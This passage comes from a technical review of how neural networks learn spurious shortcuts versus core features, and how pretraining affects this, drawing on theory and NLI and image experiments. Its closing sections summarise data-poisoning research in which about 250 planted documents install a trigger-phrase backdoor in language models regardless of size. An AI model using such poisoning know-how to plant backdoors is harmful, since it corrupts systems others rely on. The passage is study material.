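They also simulate memorisation with 1,000 training examples that have a core feature, a cue five times as large that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many coordinates of pure noise. With enough noise coordinates, a model trained in the ordinary way uses the cue for most examples and fits the exceptions using the noise, which doesn't help on new data. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, gives nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there are fewer noise coordinates than examples. It also improved robustness on standard benchmarks when applied to real networks' representations. A representation can therefore contain the core feature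 even though the cue is more prominent.

How common the counterexamples are also affects which feature a model learns first. In a simple model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the condition

cue strength × (2α − 1) > core strength,

where α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. When it holds, the loss on these examples falls at the start of training while the loss on counterexamples rises. In the two-feature model the corresponding condition is 3(1 − 2p) > 1, so the cue's weight grows faster at first unless at least a third of the examples are counterexamples.

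Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extend the argument about speed to wide networks. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. In an extremely wide network, it stays nearly constant during training. With squared loss, the error along its i-th eigenvector then shrinks as e^(−ηλ_i t), where η is the learning rate, λ_i is the eigenvalue and t is training time, so larger eigenvalues make the error shrink faster. The fast and slow rates in the two-feature model are such eigenvalues. For a linear network and data that fall into clusters, Lim and colleagues prove that directions towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster centres are at similar distances from zero. Waterbirds on water form a larger cluster than waterbirds on land, so the network learns the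 background early.

The larger clusters can keep more influence after training ends. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has size

π_k‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k its centre and σ² the average variance within clusters. Take four clusters with centres at distance 1, two with 47.5% of the data each and two with 2.5%. If σ² is 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05. If σ² is only 0.001, they are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. Imbalance therefore matters most when the examples within a cluster differ a lot, as photographs do.

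Lim and colleagues also compared pretrained and randomly initialised versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional image network. The networks had to tell cats from dogs after training on a set in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. They measured "availability", which is how closely a set of labels lines up with the kernel's top eigenvectors. In the randomly initialised network, labels that follow the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels early and late in training, and the network's test predictions followed the shortcut. In the network pretrained on ImageNet, the true labels had higher availability throughout, and the network's predictions depended more on the true labels.

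But ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had already learned the core feature. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels had higher availability even in a pretrained ResNet-18. The Waterbirds difference was noisy with the usual classification loss (0.015 ± 0.045) but clearer with squared loss (0.018 ± 0.008). These results fit the two-feature model, in which starting weights help if they favour the core feature over the shortcut.

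### A core feature that is harder to compute

In the two-feature model, the core feature is weaker than the cue but just as easy to compute. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar study a core feature that the network has to compute by combining two numbers. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same (the XOR rule). Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the cue, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

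The network has two layers and is trained from small random weights, with fresh examples at every step. The main theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, along with conditions on the network's width, learning rate, batch size and starting weights. Training lasts about as long as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR if there were no cue. As d grows, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on counterexamples.

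The proof divides training into three phases. In the first, which is very short, each neuron's weight on the cue takes the same sign as its output-layer weight. In the second, the cue weights grow exponentially and soon determine nearly every prediction, while the XOR weights grow at a similar percentage rate but from a much smaller base. By the third and longest phase, the network is already confident on the ordinary examples from which it could have learned the XOR rule. These examples now produce very little error and barely change the weights, so the XOR weights almost stop growing.

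The theorem does not apply if λ stays constant as d grows. In simulations with d = 100 and large enough λ, some neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It also retained the cue, with some neurons specialising in XOR and others in the cue.

For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate when the XOR weight overtakes the cue weight:

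τ = log(√γ / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = log((1 − λ)/λ),

where s is the XOR weight at the start of the last phase. With λ = 0.01 and s = 0.001, τ is about 84. A start ten times larger reduces it to 59, while ten times as many counterexamples reduce it to 18. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not study pretraining, but if it acted only by enlarging s, its benefit would grow with the logarithm of the head start. In this range, additional counterexamples would help more.

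### What fine-tuning inherits

Two papers from 2026 use diagonal linear networks to model pretraining and fine-tuning directly. Such a network multiplies each feature by a first-layer weight and then a second-layer weight, and adds up the results. Its output is linear in the features, but the starting sizes of the two layers' weights affect which solution training finds, because each feature's effective weight is the product of its two weights.

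In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) keep the first layer after pretraining, give the second layer a new starting size, and arrange the network to output zero when fine-tuning begins. Pretraining then affects fine-tuning only through the sizes of the first-layer weights. They prove that, among all perfect fits, fine-tuning finds the one that minimises a penalty on the effective weights. The penalty has three extreme forms, and each gives a different solution for the two-feature model at p = 0. The table assumes that pretraining gave the core feature an effective weight 20 times that of the cue.

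| What fine-tuning minimises | Final weights (core, cue) | Output on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute weights | (0, 0.33) | −1.00 |
| Sum of the squared weights | (0.10, 0.30) | −0.80 |
| Sum of the squared weights, each divided by the size of its pretrained weight | (0.69, 0.10) | 0.38 |

Minimising the absolute weights favours solutions with few features, and here the cue is the single feature that needs the smallest weight. Pretraining does not affect this result or the one in the middle row. It does affect the result in the bottom row, where the model gets counterexamples right if the pretrained core weight is more than nine times the cue weight. Anguita and colleagues also describe a fourth, intermediate regime, in which the network reuses pretrained features but still tends to use few of them. They prove that it cannot fully do both.

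The regime depends on the weights before pretraining as well as on the new second layer. Very large starting weights, or a very large new second layer, lead to the regime in the middle row, where what was learned in pretraining does not affect fine-tuning. Making the first layer small relative to the second favours solutions with few features. Anguita and colleagues tested the effect of these scales on a ResNet pretrained on 98 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned on two others, with 50 random choices of the two. Accuracy after fine-tuning improved with smaller starting weights in the early layers and with a smaller overall scale. These tests measured ordinary accuracy without a planted shortcut, so the link to shortcuts depends on calculations like those in the table.

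*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) instead studies fine-tuning that starts from the pretrained model's predictions. In the limit where the two layers are equally large, the penalty for a feature that the pretrained model did not use is its absolute weight, as in the top row of the table. For a feature it did use, the penalty is zero if the weight keeps the same sign and twice the absolute weight if the sign changes. If the pretrained model used only the core feature, the fit with the smallest penalty in the two-feature model is (1, 0), the ideal answer. If it used both features with the right signs, the penalty does not favour the core feature over the cue.

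Their main result for data without noise concerns the number of examples needed to find the true weights, which is at most a constant times

s + f₀ + m log d + log(1/δ).

Here d is the number of features, s is the number that matter for the task, and f₀ is the number of irrelevant features the pretrained model already uses. The number of relevant features that the pretrained model lacks or uses with the wrong sign is m, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With a million features, of which 100 matter, the first three terms add up to about 1,480 without pretraining. If the pretrained model already uses 90 of the 100 correctly and no irrelevant ones, they add up to about 240. In this theoretical model, learning faster from few examples does not require picking up more irrelevant features.

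Training to the end on noisy labels would fit the noise, so Declèves and colleagues stop early. Given enough examples, the model finds every relevant feature before it adds any new irrelevant one. This supports the hopeful prediction about a rare cue that correlates with the label by chance, but irrelevant features inherited from pretraining may remain. Their theorem also assumes that features are statistically independent, whereas a common cue is strongly correlated with the core feature.

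### A transformer that can copy by position

None of the theorems so far concerns a transformer, although Anguita and colleagues ran a small experiment with transformers on modular addition. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove results about a transformer with a single attention layer. The model must continue a sequence in which a special trigger symbol appears twice, repeating after the second trigger whatever followed the first.

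Each training sequence has as many irrelevant symbols before the first trigger as between the first trigger–answer pair and the second trigger. If that number is 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. The model can learn to find the earlier trigger and copy the symbol after it, a mechanism called an induction head. It can also learn the shortcut "from position 9, copy position 5". Both rules fit every training sequence, but the shortcut fails when the two counts differ.

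The model starts with all its trainable weights at zero and takes one large training step on each of its two weight matrices. Whether it learns the general rule depends on how varied the gaps are. With q_ℓ for the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, the measure is

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ).

Each gap length needs its own positional association, so varying the gap length spreads the shortcut's strength over many associations. The general rule is the same for every length, so its strength adds up across lengths. R is 1 if all gaps are 3, and about 0.27 if they are spread evenly from 3 to 8. The model learns the general rule if R is below one threshold, and fails on some new sequences if R is above a second, slightly different threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger symbols, because the general rule's strength is divided among them.

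Kawata and colleagues found the same tendency, with a less sharp transition, in a three-layer transformer trained by a standard method. Varied training data can therefore lead a transformer to learn the general rule even when no example contradicts the shortcut. This is a possible reason pretraining on varied text might help, but the experiments compare different training data for models that all start untrained. They do not test whether a transformer that has learned the general rule keeps it when fine-tuned on data where a shortcut works just as well.

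## Removing the counterexamples: tests on sentence pairs

In the two-feature model, starting weights that favour the core feature can make up for missing counterexamples. Deleting the counterexamples tests whether pretraining does the same for a real transformer. Tu and colleagues did this in 2020 with BERT and RoBERTa, after comparing both with a randomly initialised BERT.

### The same BERT from two starting points

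Tu and colleagues trained each model on MNLI and tested it on HANS, where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer for half the pairs. They also trained each model on QQP and tested it on PAWS-QQP, where paired questions share their words but often differ in meaning. They trained every model for 20 passes through the data and kept the version with the best accuracy on ordinary validation data. BERT-large has 340 million weights, about three times as many as BERT-base. The two RoBERTa models were pretrained on about 160 gigabytes of text, ten times as much as BERT. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over five seeds, with standard deviations for the stress tests.

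| Model | MNLI (ordinary) | HANS (stress test) | QQP (ordinary) | PAWS-QQP (stress test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random start | 67.9 | 49.9 ± 0.2 | 83.0 | 40.6 ± 1.9 |
| BERT-base, pretrained | 84.5 | 62.5 ± 3.4 | 90.8 | 36.1 ± 0.8 |
| BERT-large, pretrained | 86.2 | 71.4 ± 0.6 | 91.3 | 40.1 ± 1.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, pretrained | 87.4 | 74.1 ± 0.9 | 91.5 | 42.6 ± 1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, pretrained | 89.1 | 77.1 ± 1.6 | 89.0 | 39.5 ± 4.8 |

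On HANS, the randomly initialised BERT did no better than a model that always answers "entailment". Pretraining added 12.6 points, and larger models and more pretraining text raised the score further. But the overall scores overstate how well the models handle the counterexamples, because the rule gives the right answer on half of HANS. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) repeated the test with BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, and both scored 98.5% on that half. On the half where the rule fails, BERT-base scored 29.3% and RoBERTa-base scored 48.2%. If RoBERTa-large also scored 98.5% where the rule works, its overall score of 77.1% means it scored about 56% where the rule fails.

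The randomly initialised BERT also scored 16.6 points lower than the pretrained one on MNLI, so some of its deficit on HANS could come from general weakness. A second baseline without transformer pretraining, the older recurrent network ESIM, makes this less likely. ESIM scored 78.1% on MNLI, about ten points more than the randomly initialised BERT, but did no better on HANS, at 49.1%. Still, neither baseline comes close to the pretrained model's 84.5% on MNLI, and a model trained from scratch to that level might begin to handle the counterexamples too.

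Pretraining raised BERT-base's ordinary accuracy on QQP by 7.8 points but did not improve its accuracy on PAWS-QQP. A model that calls every pair a paraphrase would score about 31% there, so both the pretrained and the randomly initialised versions mostly followed the overlap rule. The pretrained version scored 4.5 points lower, slightly closer to the result of always following the rule. That difference is large compared with the variation between seeds, but the test set is small, so it is safer to conclude that pretraining did not help than that it did harm.

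### Deleting the pairs that break the rule

Tu and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models were learning from the few exceptions in the training data. By their count, MNLI contains 727 non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, or 0.2% of the training set. QQP contains 247 non-paraphrases made of identical words, less than 0.1%. Such counts depend on how one matches words, but other papers also found that the exceptions are very rare. McCoy and colleagues found 261 in MNLI, and Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found 241. Rajaee and colleagues found 782 in a subset of just 66,000 pairs.

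To test their suspicion, Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailed MNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They deleted pairs, starting with those that had the most overlap, then retrained the models and measured accuracy on HANS. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of random training pairs.

Deleting more of the high-overlap pairs lowered accuracy on HANS. Once the deletions reached 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than the models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did not change accuracy on HANS, so the drop did not come from having less data.

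The deleted 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, some 35 times the 727 strict counterexamples. Most of the deleted pairs must have had high but incomplete overlap, like one that Rajaee and colleagues quote, in which two men in wheelchairs reach for a basketball in the premise and two women do so in the hypothesis. Models also learn from such pairs that shared words don't guarantee entailment. The experiment therefore shows that pretrained models depend on a broad set of exceptions and near-exceptions, and the whole effect should not be attributed to the strict counterexamples.

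Rajaee and colleagues also trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on non-entailed pairs from SNLI, an older collection of the same type. BERT got 83.0% right when the overlap was at least 80% but not complete, and only 13.3% when it was complete. Non-entailed pairs with high but incomplete overlap may be more common in training. They may also be easier, because the one word that differs ("women" for "men") is often enough to determine the answer, whereas the sentences in a pair with complete overlap may differ only in word order.

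Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalise from a few counterexamples but does not let it extrapolate to patterns absent from the training data. The HANS scores support the first half of this conclusion, because BERT-base improved most where it had the most counterexamples to learn from. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples violate only the broad overlap rule, not the narrower subsequence and constituent versions. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the part of HANS that tests the broad rule, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later came to an apparently opposite view, that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with biases in the training data.

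RoBERTa-base scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9% on the same three parts. It gained about 11 points over BERT-base on each of the two narrower rules, although only about 110 of the counterexamples are relevant to them. More pretraining text seems to reduce the number of counterexamples a model needs. The gain could also mean that RoBERTa carries over some knowledge of syntax that does not depend on the counterexamples, but then deleting them should have lowered its scores less than it did.

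The experiment provides little evidence about how many exceptions a randomly initialised transformer would need, because that model already scored 50% and could not drop further. Krishna and colleagues' results on the Wikipedia version of PAWS suggest that, for some kinds of exception, even many counterexamples are not enough without pretraining.

### How many exceptions, and how long to train

QQP contains exceptions too, yet the pretrained models hardly learned from them. Tu and colleagues suggested that PAWS pairs are harder to learn from than HANS pairs, and tested this by training models on 11,990 pairs from each stress test and holding out the rest. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose slowly, and the models had difficulty reaching 90% even with all 11,990 pairs. It is therefore unsurprising that the 247 such pairs among QQP's 364,000 had little effect.

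HANS sentences average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have deeper grammatical structure. Within PAWS-QQP, accuracy fell as sentences became longer and more deeply nested. The perfect scores on HANS are also easier to achieve than they seem, because the held-out pairs come from the same templates as the training pairs. A model can learn those templates without learning a general way to compare who did what to whom.

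Training time matters because the model fits the counterexamples last, as in the two-feature model. Tu and colleagues tracked the loss on non-entailed MNLI pairs with at least 80% overlap while fine-tuning BERT-base. This loss took more than 15 passes to get close to zero, much longer than the average loss. Validation accuracy on these pairs levelled off around the tenth pass, compared with the fifth for all pairs.

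It is less certain how much HANS scores improve with longer training. Tu and colleagues contrast their 62.5% with the 53.8% that McCoy and colleagues got from BERT after ordinary fine-tuning, but the two groups also used different code. Rajaee and colleagues compared 3 passes through the training data with 20 in one set-up with three seeds. BERT went from 63.9% to 65.8%, a gain no larger than the variation between seeds, and RoBERTa went from 73.3% to 73.0%. Longer training evidently helps some set-ups much more than others.

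### Training on several tasks at once

If the problem is too few exceptions, training on related tasks at the same time might help a model learn more from each one. Tu and colleagues tried this using one shared pretrained network with a separate output layer for each dataset. For QQP they added MNLI, SNLI and HANS as auxiliary data, and for MNLI they added SNLI, QQP and PAWS.

With the extra data, BERT-base rose from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS-QQP and from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS. RoBERTa-base rose from 42.6% to 51.7% on PAWS-QQP but did not improve on HANS. Ordinary accuracy barely changed in any of these cases.

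The obvious suspicion is that the auxiliary stress tests taught the models about word order directly. But leaving HANS out of the auxiliary data cost BERT only 0.6 points on PAWS-QQP, while leaving out MNLI cost 3.6. A second deletion experiment then located most of the gain in QQP's own exceptions:

| Deleted before training on all the tasks | BERT-base on PAWS-QQP (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 |
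| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2 |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3 |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3 |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0 |

This is the cleaner of the two deletion experiments because it removed only strict counterexamples, 228 pairs that made up 0.06% of the QQP training set. Without them, BERT lost 7.7 of the 9.8 points it had gained from the extra tasks. The same pairs had been in the training data when BERT trained on QQP alone, but they had helped it little. Training on related tasks apparently gave the network features that made these few exceptions more informative, and Tu and colleagues believe pretraining has the same effect.

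### Negation as the cue

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) also compares a pretrained and a randomly initialised BERT on MNLI, but with a different cue. Annotators who wrote contradictions often used negation words such as "never", so a model can guess "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains one. In the paper's version of the training set, 11,158 contradictions contain a negation word, and so do 3,513 pairs with other labels. Counterexamples therefore make up about a quarter of the pairs with the cue and are far more common than exceptions to the overlap rule.

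They measured worst-group accuracy over the six combinations of label and negation. They then froze each trained network and refitted only its last layer, on held-out data with equal numbers from every group. A large improvement from this step means the network had computed the core feature but given it too little weight. They also trained a last layer to detect the negation words, to see how easily the cue could be read out. All figures are percentages.

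| BERT-base starting weights | Average accuracy | Worst group | Worst group, last layer refitted | Worst group when detecting negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.1 | 26.0 | 45.4 | 94.9 |
| Pretrained on English books and Wikipedia | 82.3 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 83.6 |
| Pretrained on multilingual Wikipedia | 80.5 | 62.1 | 72.0 | 83.9 |

The randomly initialised model scored lower on its worst group than random guessing among three labels would. Pretraining on English text raised this score by 40.1 points, and refitting the last layers left a gap of 28.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the features the network computed, and the rest from how the last layer weighted them. Negation, however, was easier to read out of the randomly initialised network. Pretraining at all mattered much more than the choice of text.

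After pretraining alone, BERT did not have the core feature ready for use. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer to BERT's pretrained weights without fine-tuning the rest, accuracy on the worst group was only 37.4%, a little above chance. Fine-tuning on MNLI raised it to 73.8%. For DeBERTa-large, a newer and stronger relative of BERT, it rose from 61.8% to 84.8%. Pretraining gave BERT weights from which it could learn the relation between two sentences, but it still needed labelled examples to learn it.

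The 40-point difference overstates the advantage of pretraining, because every model had only five passes through the data, at the same low learning rate. The randomly initialised BERT was probably still improving when training ended, since its average of 59.1% was well below the 67.9% that Tu and colleagues reached with 20 passes and more training data.

### Later encoders and decoders

Later studies of HANS have mostly left out the randomly initialised model, so they can show whether newer pretrained models still depend on counterexamples, but not how much pretraining contributes.

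Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, then continued on 66,000 pairs that a simple bag-of-words model had failed to learn or had forgotten. The second stage raised accuracy from 29.3% to 55.9% on the half of HANS where the rule fails. When they deleted the 782 full-overlap counterexamples from this stage, accuracy still reached 50.3%, and they concluded that such examples are not the main source of the gain. This seems to contradict the other deletion results, but the model had already seen every counterexample in the first stage. The result therefore shows that a model does not need to see the counterexamples twice, though it may still need to see them once. A larger deletion, of 6,350 non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap, also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the same half of HANS by 8.9 points.

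Their other experiment tested where the shortcut comes from. They gave BERT each HANS pair as a sentence with a blank to fill with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 57.5% where the rule works and 53.1% where it fails, so it had little preference for the rule. After fine-tuning on 32 examples per label, the scores were 98.3% and 3.3%, and after 512 per label they were 100% and 0.1%. However, the untuned model scored only 42.0% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33%, and a model that can barely do the task has little opportunity to show a shortcut. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) describes a similar decline, from about 62% on HANS overall to below 55% after 512 examples. Training on 32 examples for the same number of steps lowered the score less, so the additional examples contributed to the decline, not just the additional training.

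Model size also matters, but not at every scale. In *Generalization in NLI* (2021), the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT consistently did better on HANS than the base versions, but going from tiny to medium BERT made no difference, even though all of these models were pretrained. The overlap rule persists in models of this generation. *UNMASK* (2026) tested two architectures and found that intervening on word overlap lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average, more than any other cue it found in MNLI.

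Zhang and Pavlick came closest to repeating the deletion experiment with a decoder, the type of transformer that predicts the next word and is used in today's chatbots. They fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on MNLI and then on artificial pairs in which every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the HANS pairs where the broad rule fails dropped towards zero. This is a harsher test than deletion, because the second dataset not only removes the exceptions but also makes the rule predict every label correctly. Even so, a much larger pretrained model did not keep using the right rule once its training data stopped requiring it.

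Small recent models also behave much as BERT did. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, trained compact pretrained models to imitate larger ones on MNLI. With the standard method, a small DeBERTa scored 82.0% on MNLI and 52.3% on HANS, and a Qwen2.5 decoder with about 500 million weights scored 81.9% and 51.7%. Their own method adds paraphrases of the training pairs and gives more weight to those on which the larger model's answer is stable. With this method, the DeBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.0% to 68.2% when the number of original pairs increased from 5,000 to 50,000, but its accuracy on MNLI rose only from 83.3% to 87.4%. At the rate Tu and colleagues counted, the number of strict counterexamples would have risen from about 9 to about 90. This fits Tu and colleagues' account, though the number of other examples increased too.

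Results from larger decoders fit this explanation least well. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on only 1,000 MNLI pairs, which should include about two strict counterexamples. On the half of HANS where the rule fails, the models scored 39.2% and 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for BERT after 512 examples per label. Both decoders still scored above 99% on the other half, so they leaned heavily towards "entailment", but they rejected the rule far more often than they could have learned to from two counterexamples.

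The models may have acquired this ability in pretraining. Gao and colleagues trained small added matrices and left the original weights fixed, which may have helped to preserve it. The pretraining text may also have included MNLI or HANS, which have been public for years. Either way, the strict claim that pretrained models cannot generalise beyond the exceptions in their fine-tuning data describes the encoders of 2020 better than it describes these models.

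## Planting a rare cue in the training data

Tu and colleagues deleted counterexamples to test how pretrained models cope when a shortcut is common. Testing a rare cue requires the opposite experiment, planting the cue in a handful of training examples. A literature search found no study that does this with the same transformer trained from both random and pretrained weights. The closest evidence comes from image networks that are not transformers, and from transformers trained from only one of these starting points.

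### A few marked images among 50,000

Yang and colleagues used three collections of small pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They picked one class, such as the digit zero, and added a pattern to between 0 and 5,000 of its images, or up to 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They then trained a simple fully connected network on each version of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a small convolutional network, ResNet-20, on each version of CIFAR-10.

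They tried seven patterns. Three were small marks, such as a square in the top left corner, three were faint to strong noise over the whole image, and one resembled the digit one. With the strongest noise, the spurious score (the share of test images that the pattern pushes clearly towards the marked class) was significantly higher with three marked training images than with none in all six combinations of dataset and class they tested.

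Weaker patterns needed more examples. The average score correlated with how much a pattern changed the image, with coefficients between 0.84 and 0.98. On CIFAR-10, the strongest noise changed an image about 28 times as much as the smallest mark. With the largest of the small marks, the fully connected networks learned the cue from fewer than 100 images, and a convolutional network on the same digits and clothes needed slightly more. The convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did not learn it. The figure of one to three examples therefore applies to a cue that covers the whole picture, not to every cue.

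The number of weights mattered little. VGG-16, with 134 million, was slightly less affected than ResNet-20, with 270,000.

Ordinary test accuracy stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the CIFAR-10 networks, however many training images carried a pattern, so it could not be used to detect the shortcut. Adding the pattern to test images lowered accuracy even in networks trained without it, and accuracy fell further once about 10 to 100 training images had carried the pattern.

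The weights of one network suggest why so few examples are enough. The corners of MNIST images are normally empty, and a network trained on unmarked digits gave the corner pixels almost no weight. These weights grew as Yang and colleagues added a corner mark to more images of zeros. The other training images are blank in that spot, so training on them neither raises nor lowers these weights.

### Natural backgrounds and a pretrained network

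A noise pattern is an artificial cue, so Yang and colleagues also used NICO++, a collection of photographs each labelled with an object and a setting (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock or water). They removed every photograph with a given setting from the training data, then put back a few that all showed the same object. If the only autumn photographs show airplanes, for example, the network may label a bear in an autumn scene as an airplane. They counted how often the network made this kind of mistake.

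Ten such photographs among tens of thousands significantly raised the number of mistakes in five of nine trials. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 trials, so it is unlikely to explain five in nine. For the dim and grass settings, 100 photographs significantly raised the number of mistakes in every trial.

The ResNet-50 in this experiment had been pretrained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, and it still learned the cue from ten examples. Yang and colleagues did not train a randomly initialised ResNet-50 on the NICO++ photographs, so it is unclear whether one would have needed fewer examples or more. The small-picture experiments cannot answer this, because they differ from NICO++ in the cue, the network and the measure as well as the starting weights.

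### How steeply reliance rises

Yang and colleagues' theoretical model is a linear regression with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The core feature has opposite values in the two classes, plus some noise. A share γ of the positive examples also carries the cue, and no negative example does. Solving their equations gives the amount by which adding the cue to an input raises the output:

Δ = gSA / [(A + I)(B + g(1 − g)S) − g²SI], with g = γ/2.

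Here I and S are the squared sizes of the core feature and the cue. A is the variance of the noise in the core feature, B is the variance of the noise in the cue's direction, and both include any penalty λ on large weights. For very small γ, Δ is roughly γSA / (2B(A + I)).

Yang and colleagues describe the result as a phase transition at γ = 0, although the curve is continuous. It rises very steeply if the cue is large compared with the noise around it, and then flattens. The corner of an MNIST image is close to the extreme case because it contains almost no noise.

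One prediction is that pretraining weakens a rare cue by making the core feature more reliable, which corresponds to a smaller A in the formula. The opposing prediction is that pretraining strengthens the cue by making it stand out, which corresponds to a smaller B. The table gives Δ for invented values, with I = 1, S = 5, no weight penalty, core noise of 0.5 or 0.05, and cue noise of 0.1 or 0.001.

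| Share of positive examples with the cue | Noisy core, noisy cue | Noisy core, sharp cue | Clean core, sharp cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Suppose the first column of results represents training from scratch and the last represents pretraining, which sharpens both features. Compared with the model trained from scratch, the pretrained model then relies on the cue more when 0.1% of the positive examples carry it, slightly less at 1% and much less at 10%. Under these assumptions, whether pretraining helps depends on how rare the cue is, so an experiment at a single frequency could show either that it helps or that it doesn't.

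### Partial remedies

A penalty on large weights should help most when a cue is rare. In the second column, setting λ to 0.1 reduces the cue's effect from 0.24 to 0.01 when the cue's frequency is 0.1%, but only from 0.36 to 0.28 when it is 10%. At 0.1%, the weight on the core feature falls only from 0.67 to 0.63.

Real networks responded in the same direction. With a well-chosen strength, both the weight penalty and random noise added to the training images lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Neither removed the effect completely. Limiting the size of each training step did not help without lowering ordinary accuracy. A remedy that helps when the cue is rare can do harm when the counterexamples are rare, as on Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues found that a much stronger weight penalty greatly lowered accuracy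 on the worst group.

Yang and colleagues then removed the marked images and continued training for 70 more passes through the data, but the spurious score stayed about the same.

### Counting examples instead of percentages

The best evidence on rare cues in transformers comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants training examples. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a particular phrase to an unwanted behaviour. At every size, the models learned the link from 250 documents but not from 100.

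The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The effect was still similar. For a cue like this, the number of examples is a much better measure of rarity than their percentage.

The theory of a rare cue would suggest this for a single pass through the data. The total push on the cue's weight depends on how many examples with the cue the model has seen, which is the share of such examples multiplied by the length of training. Ordinary text does counteract this push a little. In a separate experiment, the effect of planted examples slowly weakened when training continued on clean text.

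The number of planted examples also largely determined the outcome when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Llama, this remained true when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. So the count matters whether training starts from random or pretrained weights. However, the two sets of experiments differed in the planted behaviour, the kind of data and the measure of success, so they cannot show which starting point needs fewer planted examples.

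These cues are also unusually easy to learn. Nothing else in a planted document predicts the unwanted behaviour, so the model keeps making a large error until it uses the phrase. With the tag "#weekend", the text of the review also helps predict the label, so the model can reduce its error without using the tag. The figure of 250 is therefore not a reliable guide to ordinary classification.

### A small cue in many examples

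In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted a cue by adding a single token (a word or other short string) to texts of one class. The token could be a date, a country name or an HTML tag. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 22 million to 8 billion weights on four classification tasks, including IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction to it:

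W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, B has 1,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 1,000 columns, where r is the rank. Ordinary fine-tuning would adjust a million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 2,000 at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64.

In one experiment, every training text in one class contained a random date. The researchers then added a date to all 25,000 test texts, whatever their true label. A model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 98.7% of them to class 0, and one trained with dates in class 1 assigned 98.0% to class 1. Since the dates varied, the models must have learned to respond to dates in general.

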